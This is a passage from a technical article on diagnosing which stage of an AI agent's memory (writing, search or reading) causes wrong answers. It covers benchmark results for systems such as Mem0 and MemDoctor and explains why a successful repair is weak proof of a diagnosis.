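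The split fits how the systems work. MemoryBank stores the original exchanges alongside its summaries, and A-Mem lost none of the facts that AgingBench checked. The other four rely mainly on extracted facts. LightMem also did well on AgingBench's loss measure, but that measure only checks whether particular names and numbers survive. BEAM's questions also cover summaries, the order of events and instructions the user gave, and a store can lose that information while keeping every name.

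A memory can work better with less information in it. When Zhou and colleagues searched only the user's messages instead of both sides of the conversation, the perfect search did worse, because some answers depend on what the assistant said. But the best ordinary search did better, probably because it had less irrelevant text to sort through. A developer who adds detail to the notes should therefore check how this affects the search.

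Because designs fail in different places, a pooled percentage depends on which systems the researchers included. For example, among the four systems Deng and colleagues diagnosed, RAG can't fail at extraction and the long-context system can't fail at retrieval. If they had included two more RAG systems, retrieval failures would have looked more common.

Which stage fails most often also depends on the kind of question. In the tests by Long and colleagues, HippoRAG 2 was right about the current state of a fact 45.4% of the time near the end of the history, and about an earlier state 50.9% of the time. It was right 13.4% of the time on questions about how the fact had changed, which require several states in the right order. A test with many such questions will show more failures in combining evidence than a test with mostly single-fact questions.

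Some questions can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Jiang and colleagues had their agent list the facts it needed for an answer and then look for each one in memory. When a question asked for a total over several sessions, the agent often listed the total as the missing fact. No record stated the total, so in 18 of 22 such cases the agent attributed the error to the writing stage. Rewriting a record wouldn't help if every item was already stored and the agent only had to add them up.

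The number of search results also affects which stage an error is traced to. In *Mem2ActBench*, embedding search scored 25.6 with one result, 29.9 with five and 28.7 with ten. Extra results make it more likely that the evidence is included, but they also give the reader more to confuse it with, so some missed retrievals may become misreadings. When Zhou and colleagues limited every system to the same number of words instead of the same number of items, the memory systems often performed worse relative to the original conversation.

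Because so many things affect which stage fails most often, a published ranking is a poor guide to a developer's own system, though it can hint at where to look first in a system of the same design. The search is the first place to check if the agent stores original text, and the notes are the first place to check if it stores only summaries or extracted facts.

### Rewriting the prompts that get the blame

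If a diagnosis is right, repairing the faulty stage should help. Deng and colleagues tested this on Mem0, which relies on several prompts. They diagnosed its failures on LoCoMo, then had an automatic editor rewrite only the prompts used by the operations they had identified as the cause.

After three rounds of prompt edits guided by a diagnosis, Mem0's score rose from 59.08% to 66.70%. When the editor worked without a diagnosis, the score fell to 44.73%, more than 14 points below where it started. Rewriting prompts can therefore lower the score, and knowing where to edit made a large difference here.

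The diagnoses didn't have to be very accurate, since even the best version of the method picked the right operation in Mem0 only 59% of the time. A plausible explanation is that one prompt affects thousands of memories, so a few correct diagnoses can reveal a mistake that it keeps causing. For example, a report that the method generated on Mem0 describes how the extraction step kept general information about the user but dropped the details. An editor needs only a few clear examples of this to add an instruction to the prompt about keeping details.

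This is a reason to trust a pattern across many failures more than any single diagnosis. A developer with one wrong library number has no such pattern, and a method that is right 59% of the time could easily point them to the wrong stage. The result also comes from one memory system and one test, and the score is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the new prompts made wrong.

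### When the repair breaks a correct answer

MemDoctor, Jiang and colleagues' system, repairs the memory and doesn't change the prompts. It runs after every answer, without feedback on whether the answer was right. The agent first checks whether the records it retrieved contain the facts it needs. If they don't, it looks further down the search results, then in earlier versions of the records. If it still can't find a fact, it rewrites the relevant record from the original conversation. It then answers again, with up to three rounds per question.

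On the 1,711 questions of Mem-Gallery, a test with conversations that include pictures, the results were:

| First answer | Questions | What the repair changed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 467 | 94 became right |
| Right | 1,244 | 44 became wrong |

The repair corrected 94 wrong answers but introduced 44 new errors, a net gain of 50 questions that raised accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. Testing the repair only on known failures would have missed the new errors.

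Whether such a repair is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is wrong to begin with. If *e* is the share of wrong answers, *r* the share of those that the repair fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks, the change in accuracy is

*re* − *b*(1 − *e*)

Here *r* is 0.201, *b* is 0.035 and *e* is 0.273, so the gain is about 2.9 points. With the same *r* and *b*, the gain would be zero for an agent that is wrong about 15% of the time, and the repair would make an agent with fewer errors less accurate. The 15% is only a rough guide, because *r* and *b* would probably change in a better agent, but a repair that helps a weak system can clearly harm a strong one.

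The benefit also varied by type of question. Accuracy rose by about 27 points on questions that ask whether a statement conflicts with the conversation, which often depend on a detail the notes had omitted. It fell by 4.3 points on questions that the agent should have declined to answer, where an agent that keeps looking for a missing fact will sometimes wrongly conclude that it has found one.

Jiang and colleagues discarded every repaired record before the next question, so their experiment can't show whether a corrected record helps with later questions. That help is the main reason to repair a memory instead of just the answer.

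### Why a successful repair isn't proof

Suppose a developer believes that a note about the user's library card is at fault, rewrites it as "The user's library number is 46912", and gets the right answer. The old note may have been wrong, or it may have been correct but hard to find because it mentioned the number at the end of a long sentence about a study group. The new note is short and matches the question closely, so even a weak search can find it. The developer would conclude that the writing stage had failed, and the search would keep missing other facts.

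A repair to the search can hide a bad note in the same way. If the note wrongly gives the user's number as 98723, the developer could have the agent search the original conversations too. The reader might then see the user's own message and correctly answer 46912, but the false note would stay in the store, where a later task could rely on it.

An agent can repair a failure without diagnosing it correctly. When Jiang and colleagues deliberately put a wrong value into a record, the agent eventually gave the right answer in 67% of the failures but named the right stage in only 57%. So the agent recovered from at least 10% of these failures without ever identifying the source. It had up to five rounds, which gave it several chances to succeed by another route or by luck.

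The reverse happened when the researchers removed a fact. The agent named the right stage 68% of the time but recovered the answer only 30% of the time. A failed repair is therefore weak evidence against a diagnosis. In one natural failure, a user shared three photos of morning glories, but the record named only one. MemDoctor rewrote the record correctly, but the agent still listed a single photo and didn't find all three until the next round. Someone who stopped after the first attempt might have decided that the record wasn't the problem.

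Simply trying again is also a surprisingly strong competitor. Jiang and colleagues compared MemDoctor with Reflexion, an older method in which the model reconsiders its answer. In their version it could also search again, but it didn't name a faulty stage or edit any memories. They attached both to two existing systems: A-Mem and MuRAG, which searches the original turns and their images. The percentages of correct answers were:

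| System and test | No repair | Reflexion | MemDoctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuRAG on MemLens | 44.1 | 48.7 | 51.8 |
| A-Mem on MemLens | 43.6 | 45.6 | 47.7 |
| MuRAG on Mem-Gallery | 75.2 | 76.1 | 76.6 |
| A-Mem on Mem-Gallery | 65.8 | 67.7 | 67.3 |

MemDoctor did better in three of the four comparisons, but the differences are small. On MemLens, which has only 195 questions, it led by six questions in one comparison and four in the other. On Mem-Gallery, it was ahead by nine questions with one system and behind by eight with the other. Much of the gain seems to come from a second attempt, which would help whether or not the diagnosis was right.

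Sometimes repairs at two different stages both help. Long and colleagues asked questions with a false premise, which the agent should correct from memory. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, Mem0 corrected the premise 14.6% of the time, and most of its failures were refusals to answer. With Gemini 3 Flash reading the same memories, it did so 59.8% of the time, so the reader seems to be at fault. But in a smaller test with three users, GPT-4o mini's score also rose from 13.3% to 26.3% when the only change was that the search results showed how closely each retrieved fact matched the question. The two repairs point to different stages, and the most likely explanation is that a cautious reader and poorly presented evidence each worsened the other's effect.

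How much a successful repair should change the developer's mind depends on how often it would succeed if the diagnosis were wrong. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the note is at fault, and that rewriting it would correct the answer 90% of the time if so. If the rewrite would also correct the answer 45% of the time when the fault lies elsewhere, a success raises the probability to

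(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 67%

If it would do so only 5% of the time, a success raises the probability to 95%. The developer should therefore make the repair as narrow as possible. Changing only the wrong digits in the old note is a better test than writing a new note that would help with almost any fault.

The developer also has to decide what counts as success. If the agent keeps booking the study room on the uncle's card, deleting the note with 98723 should stop it, but the agent still won't have the user's number and so can't book the room. A developer who checks only whether the room is booked would think the repair had failed and could wrongly conclude that the note wasn't the cause. Replacing 98723 with the user's number, 46912, tests both whether the agent stops using the wrong card and whether it books the room. Asking a few other questions that depend on the same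 note will show whether the repair fixed the memory or just one answer.
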